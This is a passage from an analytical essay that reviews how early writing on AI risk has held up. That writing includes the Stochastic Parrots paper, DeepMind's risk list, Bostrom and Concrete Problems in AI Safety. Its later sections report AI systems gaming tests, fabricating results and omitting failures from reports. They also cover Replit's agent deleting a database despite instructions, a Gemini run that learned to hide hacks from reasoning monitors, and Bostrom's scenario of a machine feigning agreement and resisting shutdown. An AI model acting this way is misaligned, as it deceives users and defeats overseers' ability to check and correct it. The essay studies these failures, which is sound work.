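Clark worked on both the 2018 report and GPT-2, and later joined Anthropic. In *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), he wrote that he still thought forecast risks would arrive if the forecasters understood the technology, but that "we have a poor record" of predicting their timing, scale and severity (quoted in Willison). He therefore warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because governments seldom give back powers once they have them.

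The record on cyberattacks supports Clark about timing, but it also shows the danger of waiting. Someone who checked the 2018 predictions at the end of their five-year window would have found few confirmed AI attacks and might have dismissed the warning, three and a half years before the surge. Clark still stood by one recommendation from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should systematically track what AI can do and how it spreads. Governments can follow that advice without predicting when harms will arrive, and it would have been as useful in 2019 as it is now.

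## The 2021 critiques of language models

OpenAI had considered how to release GPT-2 safely, but in March 2021 four researchers asked whether anyone should keep building larger language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) set out the costs and risks of models such as GPT-3, 20 months before ChatGPT appeared. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and two of her co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had led Google's AI ethics team together. Gebru left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper (she says Google fired her, Google says she resigned), and the company dismissed Mitchell two months later.

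Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their two coauthors knew the technology far better than most lawmakers did, and they wrote about language models rather than robots or scoring programs. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, and argues that such training gives it no access to what the text means. This was a risky assumption about what a model could learn, but only some of the paper's claims depend on it.

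| Claim | Main recommendation | Does it depend on models lacking meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Large models use too much energy | Measure energy use and reward efficiency | No |
| Nobody knows what is in the training data | Collect only what you can document | No |
| Models repeat and amplify prejudice | Choose data carefully, with the people affected | No |
| Readers see meaning in any fluent text | Take great care with systems that imitate people | Partly |
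| Researchers are chasing test scores | Study how models get their results, and try other methods | Largely |
| Models join word forms without reference to meaning | Describe their abilities cautiously | This is the argument itself |

### Energy

Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. The procedure was an automated search for a better network design, and Google researchers calculated later in 2021 that the estimate was 88 times too high for the search Google had actually run.

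A less famous remark in the same passage has lasted better. Bender and colleagues noted that running a model might eventually use far more energy than training it. The Google researchers estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. In August 2025 Google put the median text request to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours, and ChatGPT was then receiving about 2.5 billion requests a day. If each of those used as much as a Gemini request, the daily total would be

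2.5 × 10^9 × 0.24 Wh = 600 MWh,

so ChatGPT would use as much energy as GPT-3's training in a little over two days. This is only a rough comparison, since it mixes two companies' figures and treats a median as an average. Agents that work for hours use much more per task.

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. One person's chatbot questions account for a trivial part of that, but the total matters, especially to people who live near a new data centre and share its power grid. Duran (2026) reports in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* that Gebru still thinks data centres do devastating environmental damage and aren't really necessary. Energy figures help assess the damage, but whether the centres are necessary depends on what their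 services are worth, and the low opinion of language models is relevant to that question.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan to suffer climate harm from English-language models when nobody was building similar models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Current models cover many more languages, though they usually work less well in those with little text online.

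### Training data

The best part of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" explains why a bigger dataset of web text isn't necessarily more diverse, given who writes the text and how it is filtered. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to prefer pages resembling those in GPT-2's data. Google cleaned another large dataset by discarding every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. This removed pornography, but also pages where gay and transgender people discussed their own lives.

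Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for the resulting situation, in which nobody has described a dataset and it has become too large to describe afterwards. Later events supported them. In 2023 Stanford researchers found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Outsiders learned of those downloads through the courts, not from any description the company had published.

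Documentation has not improved much since. Developers averaged about 40 points out of 100 in the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The EU now requires a public summary of training content, which is far less than the paper recommended.

No leading developer followed the advice to collect only as much training data as it could document. Doing so would have meant giving up most of the abilities that came from scale. The recommendation makes sense without the argument about meaning, but that argument made the loss look small in 2021 to anyone it persuaded that those abilities were largely an illusion.

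The paper also warned of "value-lock", in which a model preserves old attitudes because retraining it costs too much. This has been less of a problem than expected because companies replace their models every few months and connect them to web search.

### Bias

In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," Bender and colleagues expected language models to produce both open abuse and subtler prejudice. They barely considered post-training, a second stage of training that has made open abuse uncommon in the main chat products, although xAI's Grok praised Hitler in public posts in July 2025.

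Subtler bias has persisted. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that tended to assume nurses were women. Even when a passage contained the words "nurse and his partner", the model sometimes changed the story to make the nurse female. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025) found that telling a model the user's sex made little difference to its scores on a standard knowledge test but a large difference to its salary advice. In one pair of requests that differed only in the applicant's sex, OpenAI's o3 advised a man to ask for $400,000 and a woman for $280,000.

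That pair is an extreme example, but the contrast between the two tests supports the 2021 paper's point that an auditor has to decide beforehand which groups and kinds of harm to look for. The paper added that the usual categories came from American law, and that the software auditors used to detect abusive language was biased against sentences that merely mentioned minorities.

### The octopus

For the argument about meaning, the paper relied on Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

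M ⊆ E × I

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. Each member of *M* is a pair (*e*, *i*), such as the words "Open the window!" and the speaker's wish that somebody open a particular window. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. Text contains only *e* from each pair, so a system that learns from text alone has nothing from which to learn the relation *M*.

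They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is excellent at spotting patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that in reply to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with real objects. The earlier conversation had seemed meaningful only because A was doing all the interpreting.

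Bender and Koller thought more text would not help, because people constantly say new things and the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This is the weakest step in their argument. It assumes that a learner that doesn't understand can only memorise, and leaves out the possibility that it might find general rules behind the messages, as a pupil who has worked out how to add can do sums they haven't memorised.

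"Climbing towards NLU" uses addition as one of its examples. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got answers including seven, six and ten. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM [language model]". By the time the paper appeared in July 2020, GPT-3, also a pure language model, was getting two-digit additions right every time when its prompt contained a few examples.

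### What researchers found inside the models

A wrong prediction about arithmetic doesn't show that a model represents anything beyond words. Li and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly by training a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could read off which squares were occupied, and by which player, from the network's internal activity. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the network's next moves changed to suit the altered position.

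In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported similar work on a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model also used some of the same internal representations for an idea in English, French and Chinese. When asked how it had added numbers, however, it described the method taught in school, although it had used a different one.

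*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested behaviour instead. Its tasks resembled invented languages, and a model had to go against familiar word patterns to follow an instruction's meaning. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the meaning, and even base models, which have had no post-training, did so. Familiar patterns still strongly influenced the answers, and the paper presents its result as proof that some models can abstract in this way, not that they understand as people do.

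Together these results refute the sentence that gave the 2021 paper its title, at least as most people read it. Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model was "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" and that its text was not grounded in "any model of the world". The Othello network has a model of its world, which is only a game board, and uses that model to predict moves.

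### Whether that counts as understanding

The results don't refute Bender and Koller's definition, because no model behavior could. If meaning requires communicative intent and a model has no intents, then the model doesn't understand, however well it performs. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, objects that this makes the argument circular. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a milder version of the point using the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference, the thing it stands for, and its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. A model trained on text may lack the reference and still capture much of the sense.

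Gyges also argues that the octopus thought experiment is out of date. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning if its training combined text with something outside text, such as photographs. They also conceded that unit tests, which state what code should output for a given input, offered partial grounding. Many models now learn from images, and developers reward them when their code runs correctly. This is a good argument, but Gyges overstates it by writing that every major model since GPT-4 has been trained on more than text. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were text-only models. DeepSeek's R1 also handled only text, but its developers rewarded it for correct answers, so the point about feedback applies to it.

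Bender held to her position in a 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, in which they wrote that these systems "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes that line and calls the parrot label "an insult to people's intelligence". In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), Bender and Inie advise writers to describe what people build software to do and what they use it for, and to avoid comparisons with thinking. Other researchers remain sceptical for different reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites van Rooij and Guest, who call current systems "decoys" because scientists can mistake good performance on a task for human-like cognition.

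The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) defends a narrower version, in which a stochastic parrot is a system that produces fluent text "with no informed intention" and without accountability. He argues that even a model with live timetable data is only responding to more text when it reports that a train has left. But nearly the same is true of a clerk in a windowless office, who still gives passengers reliable information. In *on flocks*, published in Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio wrote that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for systems made of agents.

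For someone writing rules, a model's abilities matter more than whether it understands. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) warns that people who think of a model as a parrot may underestimate what it can do, become more vulnerable to its risks and see less need for regulation. For example, a school that believed in 2022 that a model could only produce plausible nonsense had little reason to reconsider the homework it set.

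### Misled readers and misdirected research

The warning about readers depends on much weaker assumptions than the octopus argument. It requires only that people find the text convincing, that some of it is wrong, and that nobody is answerable for it. Bender and colleagues gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Since 2023, lawyers have filed hundreds of court documents citing cases that a model invented, and people's attachment to chatbots has led to lawsuits. Better models may increase the risk that readers are misled, since readers check less when errors are rare.

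"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" misjudged one group of readers. It expected some users to ask a model for dangerous knowledge, aware that the answers were "synthetic and therefore not credible", and to use them only as clues for a web search. Many people now ask a model instead of searching the web.

There is now some accountability for chatbot output. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about fares from its chatbot, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

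The claim about the direction of research has fared worst. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reported that about 26% of a sample of papers from the main language-processing conferences since 2018 cited BERT, Google's 2018 language model. It asked whether the field had been "led down the garden path" by models that passed tests by using shortcuts. For example, BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions. The paper was right about the tests but wrong about the direction of research. The same approach, with more training and feedback, produced the systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026. It is harder to tell what the neglected alternatives might have produced, or how many more languages they would have served.

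"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended that researchers spend less effort on scores and more on "understanding how machines are achieving the tasks", which is a fair description of the Othello and Claude studies. That recommendation has held up better than the paper's criticism of language models.

### Stanford's emergence and homogenisation

Bommasani and colleagues, writing five months later, covered many of the same harms but allowed more for unexpected developments. They organised their report around emergence, in which a system's behaviour arises from training rather than explicit design, and homogenisation, in which many products come to share the same few models and methods.

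The idea of emergence does not specify which abilities will appear, so it could hardly have been wrong as a forecast. It was useful in practice because a regulator who accepts it has more reason to keep testing models after release than one who believes that models only rearrange words.

Homogenisation is easier to test, but a footnote in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021) points out that the Stanford report used the word sometimes for shared models and sometimes for shared outcomes, such as one applicant being rejected everywhere. Shared models don't always lead to shared outcomes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that training systems on the same data reliably made them more likely to fail the same people, but that building them on the same foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

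Different models can also lead to similar outcomes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models from various companies to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Having many competing developers may therefore protect users less than one would expect. The Stanford report concluded that developers of such models owe the public more care than other developers do, because their choices affect so many products. The EU has since put that principle into law.

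### DeepMind's 21 risks

DeepMind was building large language models itself when it published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger and colleagues, December 2021). The paper describes 21 risks in six areas:

| Area | Examples | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Stereotypes, worse service for some groups | Common, though open abuse is rarer |
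| Private or dangerous information | Leaking personal data, guessing private facts | Researchers have demonstrated both |
| Misinformation | Bad medical or legal advice | Common |
| Malicious use | Fraud, propaganda, code for cyberattacks, surveillance | Common |
| Human–computer interaction | Over-reliance, exploiting users' trust | Widespread reliance; lawsuits over harm |
| Automation, access and environment | Worse jobs, lost income for artists, energy use | Energy use is rising; effects on jobs are disputed |

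DeepMind's paper is the best checklist of the three texts. It listed conversation with a machine as a separate area of risk a year before ChatGPT, and it included help with cyberattacks, which Bender and colleagues had left out. DeepMind's researchers didn't need to decide whether models understood anything, because they considered the harms of both false and correct answers. For example, a model could endanger someone by correctly guessing their sexuality from their messages.

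The list of 21 risks doesn't show which matter most. A government that had divided its money evenly among them in 2022 would have been poorly prepared for the surge in cyberattacks in 2026.

None of the 21 risks involves a model itself doing harm by operating other software, and the three texts gave this possibility marginal attention at most. In all three, harm usually occurs because a person reads a model's output, believes it, or uses it against somebody else. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to change nothing, and the harm did not depend on anyone reading or believing its output. Limiting what the agent had permission to delete would have prevented this, but watermarking machine-written text, as Bender and colleagues suggested, would not have.

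## Early technical safety research and its imagined agents

The 2021 critiques gave little attention to models that do damage by operating other software. AI safety researchers had worried for years about machines that act on their own, but they usually pictured a robot, a game-playing program or a future superintelligence. Two of their most influential texts were Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which used an office-cleaning robot as its running example.

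### Bostrom's superintelligent agent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote about a machine far more intelligent than people in nearly every field. He argued that high intelligence could go with almost any final goal, and that almost any goal would give the machine a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. Its makers would have to choose the goal, and even a small mistake could be disastrous because the machine would be so good at achieving the goal it was given.

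One such mistake was "perverse instantiation", in which the machine fulfils its goal literally, in a way its makers would hate. If the goal is to make people smile, the machine paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers change the goal to making people happy, it puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of people's brains.

Bostrom wrote that the machine in these examples might understand that its programmers had meant something else. It would still pursue the goal they had given it, and might pretend to share their wishes until it was too powerful to stop.

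Bostrom also assumed that programmers would have to give a machine the right values early, while it still understood little. If they waited until it was clever enough to understand human values and then told it to adopt them, it would already resist any change to its goal.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Two years later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, tried to discuss accidents without superintelligence, which they thought could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Like the members of the European Parliament who debated robots a year later, they chose a machine with a body. Their fictional robot cleans an office and illustrates five problems:

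- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish, and nobody has told it that vases matter.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess or disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but people don't have time to check every decision it makes.
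- **Safe exploration.** The robot learns by trying things, and some experiments, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, are too dangerous to try even once.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory, and it may not notice the difference.

Other researchers turned such problems into small computer games. In one game from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent moves around a grid that contains a box, and its reward depends only on reaching a goal. The designers also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that deducts 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, where nobody can move it again. A large gap between the two scores means the agent has earned its reward at the expense of what the designers wanted.

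### The assumptions that language models broke

| Assumption | By late 2026 | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a body or lives in a simple game | Failed: agents mostly work with code, files and websites | The examples, and the belief that systems which only give advice do little harm |
| Programmers write the reward by hand | Partly failed: some rewards come from people's preferences, others from automatic tests | Very little |
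| The agent has little grasp of what people mean | Failed | Some proposals for preventing side effects |
| Machines understand human values only once they are already powerful | Failed | Bostrom's reason for settling a machine's values before it could understand them |

The most dated claim in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is that systems which only make recommendations, such as speech systems, have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". Lawsuits over chatbots now allege serious harm from conversation alone. But the same passage also warned that machines with direct control over their surroundings could do harm that people can't correct in time, and that warning applies well to an agent with access to a company's database.

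Amodei and colleagues discussed rewards learned by a neural network as well as the hand-written kind their robot example suggests. They warned that a system could find cases in which the learned reward was far too high. Chat models have since learned to flatter users, because developers reward answers that people like. For programming, developers have largely returned to hand-written rewards, in the form of tests that the code must pass.

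The third assumption mattered most for side effects. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising the robot for changing its surroundings, for example by measuring the distance d(*s*, *s*₀) between the present state and the initial one. They noted that such a robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. It was better to compare the results of its actions with the results of doing nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when a robot is carrying something heavy. A user can now tell an agent to leave the database alone, and the model will understand. This doesn't solve the whole problem, since Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's data despite such an instruction, but it has made a general formula for "change" much less urgent.

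### A hidden mess and a false test

Reward hacking was the problem that remained most relevant after the technology changed, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose an office contains ten messes. The true score is *R** = −(messes that exist), but the robot's camera can only measure *R* = −(messes in view). If the robot cleans up six messes, both scores are −4. If it throws a rug over all ten, *R* rises to its maximum of 0, while *R** stays at −10. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns the higher *R*, so it teaches the robot to hide the messes.

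Suppose a developer asks a coding model for a function that recognises prime numbers and rewards it for every test the function passes. One of the 20 tests is faulty and requires the function to report that 7 is not prime. (*why do models task game*, a study of models that fake success, used a task with exactly this fault.) A correct function passes 19 tests, but a function with one extra line that gives the wrong answer for 7 passes all 20.

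| | Cleaning robot | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers want | A clean office | A function that recognises primes |
| What they measure | Messes in view | Tests passed |
| Honest result | Six messes gone, score −4 | Correct function, 19 of 20 |
| Shortcut | Cover all ten, score 0 | Special case for 7, 20 of 20 |
| What the user gets | A dirty office | A function that is wrong about 7 |

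A good programmer would submit the correct function and report the faulty test. The training reward favours the other one.

The calculation requires that designers can't directly measure what they want, and that they train a system hard on a substitute they can measure. It applies whether or not the system has a body or knows what the designers meant. Amodei and colleagues connected it with Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They also argued that reward hacks have general causes beyond individual designers' mistakes. They were right to look for those causes, because methods that only kept robots away from rugs would not have helped with software tests.

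*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) imagined a robot that could exploit a flaw in its reward but would not recognize this as cheating, because to the agent the flaw is simply how the environment works. By contrast, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports that language models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores, while showing that they knew users did not want this. When asked, the models disavowed cheating.

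### How often models cheat

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more often.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks that they could do honestly, such as searching a log file or training a small classifier. The share of runs in which a model used an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. In one task, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a classifier and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, worked out that the program never opened the classifier, and submitted invented figures with an empty file. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

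DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's design and pre-training, cheated in only 0.6% of cases. The two models' later training differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it shows that the tendency to cheat comes largely from what developers do after pre-training. Thaman also removed openings such as stray answer files, which cut the exploit rate by 88% without making the models less successful. Amodei and colleagues had proposed such "careful engineering" as one remedy, but it has limits, since models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

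Whether a model cheats can depend more on the kind of task than on the model. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports a test of 17 models on 38 tasks. The instructions told the models to reach a pass mark and did not suggest cheating. The models cheated in 105 of the 646 model-task combinations (about 16%), and every model cheated on at least three tasks. The rate was 30.5% on tasks that involved running a research pipeline and 2.9% on the others. A single cheating rate for a model is therefore of little use unless the tester also reports the kinds of tasks used.

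Models also search for existing solutions that have been removed. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave nine models 20 programming tasks from large open-source projects, with three attempts at each. Gui had removed the later versions of the code, which contained the solutions, and blocked internet access. Nearly every model still searched for the solution, first in the project's history, then in its deleted records, and finally across the whole disk. On one hard Linux problem, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be available. No model searched on two of the easiest tasks, one of which was to correct an email address.

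Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its only flagged action was checking which software packages were installed while it worked on a build failure, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Some of the other models' disk searches may have been equally innocent, so the count of attempts is probably too high. Gui thinks the models picked up the habit in training environments that leaked the answers. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without seeing how the companies trained the models.

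The 2017 gridworlds still expose failures in newer models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these games into text and tested four language models on them. In a game about a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one rewarded square instead of going round the course. In another, about an absent supervisor, its average visible reward was 28.09 but its hidden safety score was 13.39. They then trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, and the gap between visible reward and safety score widened.

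These results need careful interpretation because the prompts did not explain the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so some of what looked like cheating was confusion. Good scores could also be misleading, as when one model appeared to accept being switched off, as the designers wanted, but had mistaken the off switch for something to collect.

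AI companies now treat reward hacking as a practical problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes it among the risks the company tests for before release. One reason is that reward hacking may lead to other misbehaviour. In another Anthropic study, which Thaman summarises, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also became more deceptive in other situations and sometimes sabotaged work.

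### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to catch cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the company's full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026):

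| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are typical of hacks | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If there were 100 hacks at the start, about 11 would go unmentioned. If the number of hacks then grew by 26%, as their typical features did, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while anyone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

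This was a small run that produced no released model, and the 26% is an indirect measure. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. The model had learned to hide the evidence, much as the robot does with its rug. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, had warned of the same effect in March 2025.

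### Did language models refute the worry about values?

Some critics think the success of language models undermines the older fears, an argument that predates ChatGPT. The philosopher Ben Garfinkel pointed out that machines had learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, though nobody can write down exactly how to do either, and asked why they should not learn human preferences in the same way (Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*).

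Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a sharper version of this criticism against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that has long warned about superintelligence. An instruction can go wrong because it fails to capture what the person wants, or because the machine doesn't try to follow it. Barnett argued that MIRI had expected both problems to be hard, and that GPT-4 represented good progress on the first because it usually did what people meant and could judge whether an outcome was good about as sensibly as an average person. Developers might therefore use such a model as the "human value function" that nobody had been able to write by hand.

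According to Barnett, MIRI's researchers replied that they had never doubted a superintelligence would understand human values, and that their worry had always been about what it would pursue. Nate Soares, one of the group's leaders, recalled people arguing that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, and that the hard part was making it care.

The documents that Barnett quotes support both sides. In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI cited Bostrom and warned that it is not enough for a system to work out the intended goals, because its makers must also build it to pursue them. MIRI noted that people understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraception anyway. It therefore distinguished understanding goals from pursuing them long before GPT-4. But in the same agenda, MIRI called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full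 intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. In a talk that year, Soares used the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room because it was told only to fill a cauldron. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI. The broom's goal is badly specified, so Barnett is right that MIRI worried about specification too.

Like Bostrom, MIRI's researchers got the order of events wrong. In 2010 a commenter wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied "Well said." Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected machines to use language so well so early. Their early skill with language is good news for safety, because developers can now discuss values with a model, describe the behaviour they want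 in ordinary language, and retrain the model when it falls short. Bostrom had expected all of this to be impossible or to come too late.

The evidence on reward hacking supports MIRI's distinction between understanding a goal and pursuing it. In one experiment in *why do models task game*, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a web dashboard draw its charts faster without changing their appearance. Early in one run, it noted that the output had to stay the same, and it twice undid changes that broke this rule. Then it noticed that no automatic check would catch the difference, submitted a version whose output matched the original only 7.7% of the time, and did not mention the mismatch in its description of the work. The model did this in only 2 of 77 runs, so "knows but doesn't care" poorly describes its usual behavior. The study also found cases in which models seemed to convince themselves that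 they had succeeded.

A year after his essay, Barnett restated his main point, which was that many people around 2015 expected a machine to follow its goal literally, whereas language models usually act on what the user meant. That is true of requests in English, but literal behavior now occurs mostly in training, where models learn to satisfy a test exactly as its author wrote it.

Whether Barnett's value function would work depends on how developers use it. Baker and colleagues found that GPT-4o could detect a more capable model's reward hacking by reading its reasoning, so one model's judgment is already useful for inspecting another's work. Using that judgment as the reward in training is riskier, because the model being trained is then rewarded for exploiting the judging model's mistakes. GPT-4's sensible answers to moral questions are weak evidence about how well its judgment would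 work as a reward, because nobody had trained another system to exploit its mistakes.

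## What the durable analyses had in common

In each of the eight cases an assumption about the technology failed, and in each some of the advice still works.

| Text | Assumption | Stated? | Load-bearing? | What happened | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament on robots, 2017 | AI has a body | No | Yes, for the register and insurance | Chatbots spread before robots | Honesty about machines; the warning about attachment |
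| Frey and Osborne on jobs, 2013 | Machines will not soon create or converse well | Yes | Yes, for the ranking of jobs | Language models do both | Caution about physical work in unpredictable places |
| White House report, 2016 | A chasm separates narrow AI from general AI | Yes | Yes, for setting general AI aside | Models became broad step by step | The milestones to watch for |
| OECD definition, 2019, and New York hiring law, 2021 | AI predicts, scores or recommends | No | Hardly for the OECD; yes for New York | Chat models write free text for anyone | The OECD's principles; the impact ratio |
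| EU AI Act proposal, 2021 | Each system has an intended purpose | No | Yes, for the risk classes | General-purpose models have no such limit | Rules for products sold for one use |
| Malicious-use report, 2018, and GPT-2 release, 2019 | Attackers combine specialised tools; the main danger is false text in bulk | Partly | Yes for OpenAI's tests; no for the argument about costs | General assistants and agents arrived | Cheaper attacks reach more victims |
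| Bender and colleagues on language models, 2021 | Text alone gives no access to meaning | Yes | For some claims only | Models learned more than word patterns | Criticism of training data; concern for misled readers |
| Bostrom, 2014, and Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Machines grasp what people mean only late, or hardly at all | Partly | Yes for Bostrom's timing; no for reward hacking | Skill with language came early | Reward hacking |

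These eight texts are a poor sample because they are famous. People remember a document because it was vivid, influential or badly wrong, and they forget a dull guideline that a hospital followed without trouble. All eight also come from Europe, North America or an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Even in Corrêa and colleagues' much larger collection, only 5.5% of the documents came from China and 0.5% from India. Eight cases are enough to show that a simple rule about durability has exceptions, but not to measure how much any one feature helps an analysis last.

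### Four explanations

Several texts lasted because they explained how a harm comes about, not just the machine that causes it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a cleaning robot to illustrate reward hacking, but its account fits models that write code equally well. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" argued that targeted fraud would become cheaper, and that argument holds whatever software the criminals use. Its prediction about tailored political messages has done less well, although it also described a mechanism. The fraud argument relied on costs and profits that criminals have always faced, whereas nobody in 2018 had measured how a machine persuades people in conversation.

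Conditional claims have a mixed record. DeepMind's 2021 list of risks covered the harms of correct answers as well as wrong ones, so it stayed useful as models improved. Frey and Osborne's 2023 forecast of a plateau was conditional too, but its exception for major breakthroughs helped nobody who relied on the forecast. A condition is useful only if readers can tell when it has been met and know what to do then. Readers could tell when the White House council's milestones had been met, but not what to do next.

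Stating an assumption makes a mistake easier to find. The council gave its reasons for believing in a chasm between narrow and general AI, so anyone could have compared them with GPT-3 in 2020, but giving those reasons didn't make its conclusion last longer. The British group that met in 2010 took it for granted that robots would have bodies, yet its rules still suit chatbots because it addressed them to the people who design, sell and use machines.

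The OECD repaired its definition in 2023 with a few words, which is the best argument for revision. New York City's officials could also have revised their narrow definition after ChatGPT appeared, but they kept it. Frey and Osborne revised their views but added a new assumption that soon failed. Amodei and colleagues' account of reward hacking needed no revision.

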